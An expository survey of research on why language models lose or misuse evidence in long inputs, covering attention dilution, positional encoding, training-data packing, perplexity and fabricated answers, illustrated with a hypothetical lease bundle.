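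Zhu and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism by replacing the relevant sentence in a prompt with a distractor of the same type and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The models trained with and without EXACT behaved similarly when the evidence was close, but when it was 4K to 16K tokens away, replacing it lowered the EXACT model's preference more. This pattern supports the proposed mechanism because a general improvement would not have produced it.

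Training on a wide range of lengths may work better than matching the longest inputs in use. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared a training set weighted towards 128K-token examples with one that kept a wide range of lengths. Training on the varied set gave scores 1.3 points higher on extracting a single fact, 0.1 higher on extracting several and 1.7 higher on reasoning. These models read images as well as text, so the result may not carry over to text documents such as leases.

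### Distances that rarely occur in training

For each token, a model's attention mechanism scores the earlier tokens and draws most of its information from those with the highest scores. The scores depend partly on how far apart two tokens are, and training includes far more examples of short distances than of long ones.

In a sequence of L tokens, a distance of d occurs L − d times, because the later token of the pair can be any token except the first d. With L = 2,048, neighbouring tokens provide 2,047 pairs, while only one pair is 2,047 tokens apart. Adding up the counts shows that the share of pairs at least d apart is roughly

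(1 − d/L)²

Even if every document fills its sequence, only a quarter of token pairs are more than half a sequence apart, and about 6% are more than three-quarters apart. Shorter documents skew the counts further toward short distances because they contribute no pairs at the longest ones. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, examined SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens, using sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20% of pairs were more than 1,024 tokens apart, and fewer than 5% were more than 1,536 apart.

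An and colleagues pretrained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama, one with 2K-token sequences and one with 4K-token sequences. At intervals during training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and asked the model for them. They measured effective context length by lengthening the text in steps of 128 tokens until the model could no longer find two of the four. The 4K model reached an effective context length of 1.4K tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the 2K model needed about a trillion.

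The two models looked much more alike when the researchers compared them by how often the relevant distance had occurred in training instead of by total training. Both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times. This is consistent with the counting formula, by which full 4K sequences contain a distance of 1,400 about twice as often per token as full 2K sequences do. However, An and colleagues could change these frequencies only indirectly, through the sequence length and the amount of training, and they had only two models.

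An and colleagues' second experiment tested a change to existing models. If long distances are hard because their position numbers are rare in training, giving distant tokens numbers that are more common in training should help. Their method, STRING, does this while the model is running and requires no further training. In a sequence of nine tokens, the last token's distances from each token, including itself, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING changes these to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small constant to the first six numbers so that the model still treats the nearest tokens as nearest. With their settings, a model trained on 90,000-token sequences would treat a token 80,000 positions away as though it were 50,128 away.

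| Test | Model | Original score | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden numbers | Average of seven models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| Four hidden numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| RULER at 128K | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER at 128K | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER at 128K | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| Finding the value for a given key | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.2 | 76.1 |
| Questions about long English texts | Llama 3.1 70B | 13.7 | 16.7 |

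The weights and the texts were the same with and without STRING, so the models must already have been able to use much of the distant information, but the way they encoded its position interfered. This fits the results of the pretraining experiment, though it doesn't prove that the problem was the rarity of large position numbers in training, since they could be hard for some other reason. The benefit also depends heavily on the task. The gain was very large for finding the value for a key, which resembles looking up a tenant's rent, while the score for questions about long texts rose by only 3 points.

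*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) counts undertrained positions among the fundamental limits on language models, although it also suggests training schedules to counter them. "Fundamental" seems too strong for a problem that renumbering alone can reduce this much. Developers can also address it during training with methods, described in *LongReD* (2025), that leave gaps in the position numbers of a short text, so that the model can be trained on large distances without long documents. Such texts still lack the other difficulties of a lease bundle, such as hundreds of clauses that differ only in a name and a figure.

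### What the distant text is needed for

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) argues that what a model learns depends on where the useful information lies, whereas counting distances treats every pair of tokens as equally useful for training. The paper studies Rotary Position Embeddings (RoPE), which Llama, Qwen and many other models use to encode position. RoPE rotates parts of each token's internal representation by angles that grow with its position, some quickly and some slowly. Fast rotations distinguish neighbouring tokens well but soon repeat, while slow ones cover a long stretch of text but barely separate neighbours.

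A rotation that advances by an angle θ per token can order distances unambiguously up to π/θ. Wu and colleagues prove that when the relevant information lies within a distance W, the most useful rotation is the fastest one that still covers that range, θ = π/W. They tested this by training small attention-only networks on sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, where the underlying value stayed constant within blocks. They varied the block length from 32 to 2,048. With longer blocks, the networks came to rely on slower rotations. The fitted angle was 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π divided by the block length.

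Every sequence in that experiment had the same length, so the number of token pairs at each distance stayed constant, yet what the networks learned still changed. The counts used by An and colleagues therefore can't be the whole explanation. A corpus of long documents may give a model little practice in using distant evidence if the next word usually depends on the last few paragraphs.

The theory also predicts when position interpolation will fail. This common method extends a model's context window by slowing all the rotations by the same factor. With a factor of four, each rotation covers four times the distance but separates neighbouring tokens only a quarter as well. The method works if the relevant distances in a longer text are scaled-up versions of those in training, as Wu and colleagues find is roughly true of natural language, but works badly otherwise. On long lists of separate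 arithmetic problems, interpolation let Llama 2 7B get some answers right beyond its original 4,096-token window, but it lowered accuracy across the range of lengths.

A lease bundle resembles the list of problems in that adding another hundred leases doesn't change the distance between Okafor's name and her rent, though it may move her lease farther from the question. A model would need to cover more text and still tell which figure belongs to which name. Wu and colleagues did not test documents of this kind, so how much precision current models lose on them is unknown.

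### Claims cut off from their evidence

Training data can also directly teach a model to write things its input does not support. A common way to prepare pretraining data is to join all the documents end to end and split the result into equal sequences. Any document that straddles a split loses part of its context. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a report that an earthquake struck at 7 a.m. on Monday, followed by a summary that mentions Monday morning. If the split falls between the two, nothing in the summary's sequence supports the mention of Monday morning, but the loss still rewards the model for predicting it.

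A toy process shows that more data would not repair the damage. A coin toss sets the first symbol of a sequence, and each later symbol matches it with, say, 90% probability. A model trained on whole sequences learns that the first symbol is the source of the others, so it predicts that the second will match with 90% probability. A model that never saw the first symbol together with the rest learns only that later symbols tend to agree. When given a first symbol, this model treats it as another noisy copy and predicts a match with 82% probability. In the housing company example, the equivalent model would give the lease no more weight than any other mention of the rent.

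Ding and colleagues' remedy, best-fit packing, cuts only documents longer than a whole sequence, then fits the pieces together into sequences. It produces less than 0.003% more sequences than the usual method. They compared the two methods by pretraining text models with 13 billion parameters and code models with 7 billion parameters on each.

| Measure | Sequence length | Usual splitting | Best-fit packing |
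|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with an undefined name, MBPP (lower is better) | 2K | 9.52% | 3.97% |
| Programs with an undefined name, HumanEval (lower is better) | 2K | 5.10% | 2.41% |
| Correct answers from an altered passage | 2K | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| Correct answers from an altered passage | 8K | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| Faithfulness score, news summaries | 2K | 32.8% | 39.6% |
| Faithfulness score, news summaries | 8K | 48.9% | 49.7%* |
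| One-sentence summaries with no detected hallucination | 2K | 86.2% | 85.6%* |
| One-sentence summaries with no detected hallucination | 8K | 84.5% | 85.8%* |

\* Difference not statistically significant.

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in hallucination of up to 58.3%, comes from the first row. An undefined name is one that a program uses without defining, and software can detect it reliably. It is a fair analogue of an unsupported claim, but the reduction is weak evidence of the size of the effect in prose. In the altered passages, which are closer to the lease problem, the researchers replaced the true answer with another name, so a model that relied on its memory would get the question wrong. Best-fit packing helped on these passages at both lengths.

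The evidence from summaries is weaker. Only the news summaries at 2K showed a clear gain in the table's scores. When asked for three sentences, the model with best-fit packing also wrote 3.1 on average instead of 4.9, so some of the improvement may come from following the requested length more closely.

Truncation has the most direct experimental link to unsupported output among the differences discussed here, but it probably matters less in long-context training. Longer sequences mean fewer splits, and each split can cut at most one document. The web corpus that Ding and colleagues used filled about 260 million sequences at 2K and 65 million at 8K, and would fill about 4 million at 128K. The benefit on altered passages also shrank, from 5.4 points at 2K to 3.0 at 8K. A model pretrained on short sequences might keep habits it learned from truncated texts after its developer extends the window,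 but the experiments stopped at 8K and did not include an extension stage.

### What average loss conceals

These problems may not show up in the training loss, which developers usually report as perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because perplexity is an average, a model can score well while making little use of distant text.

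In a hypothetical report of 1,000 tokens, five tokens are figures that appeared only in an appendix 100,000 tokens earlier. A model that finds the figures gives each of the five a probability of 0.9, and an otherwise identical model that misses them gives each 0.01. The difference in average loss is 5 × ln(90) / 1,000, or about 0.0225, so the second model could get every figure wrong with a perplexity only about 2% higher.

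*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) provided early evidence of the problem. It found that Llama 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, achieved perplexity comparable to that of models with long windows. Fang and colleagues traced the discrepancy to individual tokens by comparing each token's log probability given the full text with its log probability given only a short stretch of preceding text. In a collection of government reports, most tokens had a difference below 0.5, and fewer than 10% had a difference above 2, meaning the distant text made them more than seven times as probable.

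The researchers then calculated perplexity only on tokens that depended strongly on distant text and that a capable model could predict, a measure they called LongPPL. They compared how closely LongPPL and ordinary perplexity correlated with test scores across a range of models. A correlation near −1 is best, because models with lower perplexity should score higher.

| Test | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
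|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

LongPPL requires a strong second model to select the relevant tokens. When Fang and colleagues had each model select its own tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones.

Earlier studies differed on whether distant text helps only a few tokens. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that it helped a subset of tokens, including those a model could only copy from far back. But *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that in almost all settings, doubling the context lowered perplexity for over 40% of tokens and raised it for fewer. Both findings can hold if distant text helps many tokens slightly and a few a great deal. A name or a rent figure is among those few, and small improvements on other tokens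 can hide a model's failure to find it.

Fang and colleagues also changed the training loss to give tokens that benefit from distant text up to five times the normal weight. After 200 steps of training Llama 2 7B on books, accuracy on LongEval, a retrieval test, was 24% with the ordinary loss and 46% with the new one. The RULER score rose from 42.7 to 49.7, but the score on LongBench, which covers a broader range of tasks, rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, likewise suspect that weighting every token equally contributes to poor long-context performance. EXACT applies a simpler version of the idea, based only on how much text precedes a token and not on whether the token depends on that text.

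Work from 2026 shows that perplexity can mislead in either direction. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test, interpolation could lower overall perplexity even when the model got few answers exactly right. At 16K, the model's perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 it would have achieved by giving each digit an equal chance. In *HE-SNR* (2026), perplexity rose early in a model's extension to 128K, even though the model improved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. The paper's explanation is that the model had become less certain of its top choice but still kept the right token among its ten most likely.

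### Examples of questions and answers

The retrieval tests above measure grounding, so a model that does better on them may still invent a rent for Daniel Reyes. Fine-tuning examples are more directly relevant to that behaviour because they show the model when to answer and when to abstain.

Long examples can be very rare in fine-tuning data. *Skrull* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), citing Meta's description of Llama 3, reports that 99.89% of that model's fine-tuning examples were short, averaging under 1,000 tokens. The other 0.11% averaged about 37,000 tokens, so they made up a larger share of the text, roughly 4% or more of all tokens. Practice varies between developers. *Skrull* also reports that Qwen2.5-Turbo used 40% long sequences while extending its context window, although that may refer to a different stage of training.

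They also measured public datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chatbots, and ChatQA2-Long-SFT, which is for long-context fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Under 1K tokens | Under 8K | Under 32K | Longest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 87.12% | 99.87% | 99.98% | 1,643K |
| ChatQA2-Long-SFT | 21.92% | 40.43% | 99.86% | 99K |

Even in the dataset meant for long contexts, only about one example in 700 reached 32K, and the longest was little more than half the length of the lease bundle. A model fine-tuned only on this data would have had no examples of answering questions about an input as long as the bundle, though it might still manage by generalising from shorter documents.

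The share of unanswerable questions in the training data could matter more for fabrication than document length does, but length statistics don't show it. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 short examples, 1,000 of them with no answer in the document, and 100 long examples, all answerable. A model could fit this data perfectly by learning to abstain when a short document lacks the answer but to always answer on long documents. This is a conjecture, but a developer could test it by varying the share of unanswerable questions among the long examples while keeping everything else the same.

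### What outsiders cannot check

For most deployed models, nobody outside the developer can compare the training inputs with lease bundles. An and colleagues pretrained their own models partly because the training data of most open-source models are opaque. Xu and colleagues could not obtain Llama 3's fine-tuning data, so they plotted public datasets with a similar skew instead.

Comparing long-context training data with real inputs requires knowing how the developer packed and masked the documents, how it weighted the tokens, and what share of the questions at each length had no answer, in addition to the context window and document lengths. Open weights can partly substitute for this information. Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights and activations to see which rotations the model relied on, and their controlled experiments link that pattern to the distances that mattered in training.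 The pattern doesn't show how often the model was trained to say that a document had no answer.

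## How a model loses evidence in a long input

Open weights also let researchers follow a single sentence through a model. Suppose a sentence in the 180,000-token lease bundle gives Maria Okafor's rent as $1,450, and a user asks after the bundle what her rent is. For the sentence to determine the answer, the model must give it enough attention, connect the figure with Okafor rather than another tenant, and use the figure over what it learned in training, and it can fail at any of these steps.

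Some studies can show a cause because they change one thing, such as a calculation inside the model or the position of the evidence in the input, and check whether the answers change. Other studies record what happens inside a model when it makes errors, which shows only a correlation.

### How attention divides its weight

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. At the last token of the question, a head gives every token so far a score z for how well the two match. A function called softmax turns the n scores into weights:

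weight of token j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The head uses these weights to average information from all the tokens. The weights sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose the token with Okafor's rent has a score of s + D and each of the other n − 1 tokens has a score of s. The weight on the rent is

e^(s + D) / (e^(s + D) + (n − 1) × e^s) = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

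because e^s cancels. With D = 8, e^D is about 2,981.

| Tokens in the input (n) | Weight on the rent if D = 8 | D needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 180,000 | 0.02 | 13.2 |

This loss of weight is called dilution. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version. If m competing tokens score within Δ of the relevant token, the relevant token's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ)). The lead it needs to keep a given weight therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of close competitors. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay between fixed limits, every token's weight shrinks towards zero as the input grows.

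The table assumes a single head, a single relevant token, a lead that stays the same at every length, and equal scores for all the other tokens. The last assumption strongly affects the result. If 99,000 of the other tokens in a 100,000-token input scored 8 points below the remaining 999, the weight on the rent would be 0.74 instead of 0.03. A long stretch of irrelevant text may therefore take very little weight from the relevant token. The lease bundle is a harder case, because it contains hundreds of other rents.

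In practice, models also put much of their attention on the first few tokens of the input, which act as "attention sinks" for weight that no relevant token attracts. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a model with standard fine-tuning put 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context, compared with 41.4% after training designed to counter dilution.

### What can offset dilution

A model has many attention heads, and Okafor's rent may have a much larger lead in one than in the others. Training can also spread the scores further apart. Doubling every score turns a lead of 8 into 16, which raises the rent's weight at 100,000 tokens from 0.03 to 0.99. But according to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), sharper attention can put too much weight on a near-match. If another tenant's rent scores slightly higher than Okafor's, sharpening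 widens that lead.

Another option is to make the scores grow with the length of the input. Multiplying them by c × ln(n), where c is a number the model can learn, turns e^D in the formula into n^(cD). This grows faster than n whenever cD is greater than 1, so the weight on the rent no longer falls towards zero. Developers can also replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that with such a function, k relevant tokens whose scores are far enough above the rest can keep a weight of 1/k each, however long the input is.

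Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a trained model and then tried to reverse it. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model reads a collection of short documents and outputs the code of the one that best answers a query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On real web searches, it chose the right document 95.8% of the time at about 45,000 tokens and 0.2% at a million. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

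The researchers restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each document, so unfamiliar distances can't explain this collapse. The model also retained some information about which document was right. At every collection size, individual attention heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, although the heads also did worse as the collection grew.

The researchers then scaled the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and limited how many documents took part in attention in the middle layers. Accuracy at a million tokens rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, about the same as the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base. Because both changes acted directly on attention, the improvement is good evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse. However, the model was small and was given about 40 times as many documents as in training.

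Bansal and colleagues instead briefly trained a model on passages from an input before asking it questions about that input. They changed only the weights that produce the queries, which are the current token's side of each match, and kept the stored representations of the input fixed. The average scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, two collections of long-document tasks. The gain fits the dilution theory, but training on a document could help for other reasons too. Letting the model write out more reasoning helped little at long lengths in their tests. They argue that this is because each new token of reasoning uses the same attention, so it can carry little of the evidence if it puts little weight on it.

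### Where the sentence sits in the input

A model's accuracy also depends on where the relevant sentence is in the input. Several studies found a "lost in the middle" effect, in which models do best with information at the beginning or end of the input. Some studies of inputs around 100,000 tokens long did not find this effect. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that the results differ because the effect depends on how much of the context window the input fills.

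Researchers tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens on true-or-false questions about short passages. They placed each passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total input length from 6% to 100% of the model's window. When the input filled up to about half the window, accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage for passages at the start faded, while the advantage for those at the end remained. When the input filled the whole window, accuracy tended to be highest for passages at the end and lowest for those at the start.

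The lease bundle fills 90% of a 200,000-token window. If the pattern carries over, the start of the bundle would be the worst place for Okafor's lease, even though the earlier findings would have suggested putting it there. Because the study moved the passage and compared the results, it shows that position affects accuracy, but not why. Veseli and colleagues suspect that pretraining mostly on short sequences contributes to the effect.

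For each question that required reasoning, the researchers also asked a simpler one about a fact it depended on. Llama 3.1 70B answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the simpler question right, and 42% when it got the simpler question wrong. The fact's position in the input mattered much less when the model had found the fact. These results are correlational, because the researchers sorted cases by the model's own success, but they suggest that much of the position effect comes from failing to find the evidence.

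A model can be less accurate with badly placed evidence than with no evidence. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked models whether claims were true and placed the evidence at 11 different positions in inputs of up to 16,384 tokens. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time with no evidence, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, with the evidence in the middle of the longest input. When the evidence was at the very beginning or end, its accuracy was at least 67% at every input length. Position made less difference to the larger and newer Qwen3-32B.

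### When the model can recite the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding the evidence is enough for a model to answer correctly. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of other text between them. The tasks included school mathematics, programming, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, and sums of three numbers from a list. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and question exactly.

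With essays added to the input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers removed possible causes of the drop one at a time.

| Added material | What differs from the short problem | Fall in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, Llama and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
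| Spaces between evidence and question | Length, distance and a long run of spaces | 7 to 48 points |
| Spaces before the evidence | Length and a long run of spaces | Up to 20 points |
| Hidden text between evidence and question | Distance only | 7.9 to 50 points |

In the second condition, the evidence was right next to the question, so distance can't explain the losses there. In the third condition, the researchers masked the added text so that the models could not attend to it, but kept the original position numbers. The models attended to the same tokens as in the short problem, with a gap in the numbering, so neither dilution nor distraction can explain the losses in that condition.

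Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that masking itself disrupts the model. Training rarely if ever includes an empty gap of 30,000 positions. Liu placed one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in 32,000 tokens of neutral text and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. Accuracy was 96% to 99% with the neutral text visible and 48% to 54% with the same text masked.

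Padding an input with spaces can lower accuracy much more than padding it with neutral text. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no added text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. The losses Du and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from how unusual the inputs were, not just their length. That fits the argument about training distributions better than the idea that length itself is harmful. Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, so length alone may still harm reasoning in longer inputs.

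"Perfect retrieval" was measured in a separate run, where the models recited the evidence when asked, so it doesn't show that they used all of it when solving the problem. Accuracy improved when a model recited the evidence and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 added tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. On the short problems it rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the benefit may come from the extra step rather than the shorter input.

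The commercial models in the study mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the sums, and GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

### Near-matches and facts attached to the wrong name

When Liu also replaced the neutral text with statements in the same format as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop seemed to come from statements that gave the river a different code. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, five models were right at least 97% of the time when no statement contradicted the evidence and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did.

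This result is less alarming than it looks, because inputs of 32,000 tokens contained an average of about 50 rival codes for the same thing, and the task had no rule for choosing between them. A model that gave a rival code was repeating one from the input. The equivalent in the lease bundle is an amended lease, where the right answer depends on the test's conflict policy. Other tenants' leases are more like Liu's statements about other things, which did little harm in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Liu could not measure their effect in longer inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a contradiction.

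Liu recorded how much attention the evidence received in each of 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the correct code fell, while the logarithm of input length explained 2% to 8%. Liu notes that attention predicted the drop but was not shown to cause it, because the experiment never changed attention directly. In inputs without a contradiction, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, though there was also much less error to explain.

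A model can also find the right kind of fact but attach it to the wrong name, for example by reporting the rent from the next lease as Okafor's. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied these binding errors in 16 public models. Each input listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the right action word from a model's internal state.

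When a model gave the wrong word, the probe still found the right one about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight words. In many of these cases, the model had the correct pairing in its internal state but didn't use it. Because this finding is only a correlation, the researchers also shifted the internal state towards the probe's answer whenever the probe and the model disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

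The repair also spoiled some correct answers, up to 36% of them in one model. The inputs were far shorter than a lease bundle, and the best of the 16 models, Qwen2.5-14B, already answered 97.9% correctly. These results don't show how often a current commercial model would confuse two tenants among 300.

Text that doesn't contain the answer can still affect what a model answers. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given irrelevant text combine the expected type of answer with details from the question or the text. It traces this to competing pathways inside the models, one that relies on the question and one that draws on the surrounding text. A model could invent a rent for Daniel Reyes in the same way, by taking the type of answer, a monthly sum, from the question and the figure from the other leases. The experiments used questions about general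 facts, so this is only an analogy.

### When memory replaces the input

A lease may require 45 days' notice when most leases in the training data require 30. A model that answers 30 has used what it learned in training instead of what the lease says. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested whether this error becomes more common as the input grows in *Harnessing the Unseen* (AAAI, 2026).

The researchers chose 300 questions for each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only those that the model answered consistently from memory. They then paired each question with a passage that either agreed with the remembered answer or contradicted it. To vary the input length, they changed only the amount of irrelevant text around the passage. Both models followed the passage less often when it contradicted their memory, and for Llama this gap grew with length to as much as 10 points. The share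 of answers taken from memory also rose with length.

Because only the filler changed, the study shows that a longer input can make these models rely more on memory, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Attention dilution is plausible, since it would weaken the passage's influence without affecting the model's memory, but Fu and colleagues did not measure attention.

They also tested STRING, the method of renumbering distant positions that improved retrieval in An and colleagues' experiments. It helped again when the text contained the answer. When the text was irrelevant, however, models using STRING took more wrong answers from the text, while models using ordinary numbering tended to answer correctly from memory. The input supports neither kind of answer. A change that improves grounding could therefore make a model more likely to report a rent from another lease as Reyes's, though the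 study didn't test whether models would abstain.

A model can also lose evidence after attention has gathered it. Each layer has a feed-forward network that processes every token separately after the attention step. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined models that had received enough information to answer, in tables or graphs written out as text. Unsupported answers were consistently associated with feed-forward layers failing to represent that information, while attention patterns varied from task to task. This association does not establish a cause, but it is a reason to doubt that attention explains every case.

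### Unsupported claims late in long summaries

As a model writes a long answer, it also attends to the text it has already written. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied where unsupported claims fall in summaries up to 30% as long as the source. They broke each summary into small factual claims and had another model score how strongly the source supported each one, with 1 meaning full support. They then averaged the scores over each fifth of the summary.

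| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4K tokens | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8K tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 4K tokens | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 8K tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Llama's summaries were less well supported by the source towards the end, as were those of Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, but Mistral's showed no consistent decline. Summary length mattered more than source length, at least up to 8,000 tokens. The scoring method compares each claim with one part of the source at a time, so it may give low scores to closing sentences that correctly combine several parts. But human summaries of news articles didn't show the same decline, which suggests that it isn't just a feature of how people write summaries.

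The researchers suspect that the models attend more and more to their own text and less to the source. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral treated the three about equally. The two models also had different error patterns, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence that attention causes the errors.

Summarising the source in pieces and merging the results raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 and barely changed the score for the first fifth. Because this intervention shortens both the source and the text the model writes at each step, we can't tell which change helped. A decoding method that strengthens the influence of the source improved scores for the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64, which suggests that the late errors don't come only from too little attention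 to the source.

### From lost evidence to a confident answer

If the model loses the sentence about Okafor's rent, it is unlikely to answer correctly, because little else in the bundle indicates that she pays $1,450. As with unfamiliar input, the loss doesn't determine whether the model will be unsure, settle on one wrong figure, or abstain.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the model failed at grounding and wrongly abstained, but it did not fabricate an answer. The problem set x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 to x2 + 46, and 25,000 spaces separated these definitions from the question. The model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that it could not determine x3.

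Attention weights sum to one whether or not the input contains relevant evidence, so attention does not automatically indicate that evidence is missing. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, the overall size of the attention output hardly changed as the right document's share of it collapsed. Later layers received a signal of about the usual strength, made up almost entirely of other documents. Attention sinks could in principle help a model detect that nothing matched, but the model would still have to learn to abstain in those cases.

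Like Tong and colleagues' addition experiment, most of these studies don't show how confident the model was in its wrong answers. At 32,000 tokens, Liu's competing statements typically cut the probability of the right code by more than 99%, but the lost probability could have gone to a single wrong code or been spread across many. Near-matches make a confident error more plausible than neutral filler does, because they supply a specific wrong figure.

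The bundle contains no sentence about Daniel Reyes's rent, so an invented figure for it can't be the result of lost evidence. Even a model with perfect attention would find nothing relevant. Whether its output then states that the rent is missing or gives a figure depends on what its training rewarded.

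## Why models answer when the evidence is missing

No lease in the bundle names Daniel Reyes, so a model asked about his rent should abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a revision of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explains why it might give a figure anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces plausible errors even from perfect data, and that these errors survive later training because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

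When asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek produced three different expansions, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the outputs included "I don't know" or an equivalent.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

The pretraining argument rests on a theorem showing that a pretrained model that is bad at telling valid text from errors must also be bad at writing valid text.

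The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training texts follow a distribution P, here over whole texts, and all of them are valid. The model gives each text x a probability p(x). Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the generation error rate, the total probability that the model gives to texts in E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half the items are valid texts drawn from P, and half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely. The model serves as the classifier: a text counts as "valid" if p(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
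- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total that P gives them.

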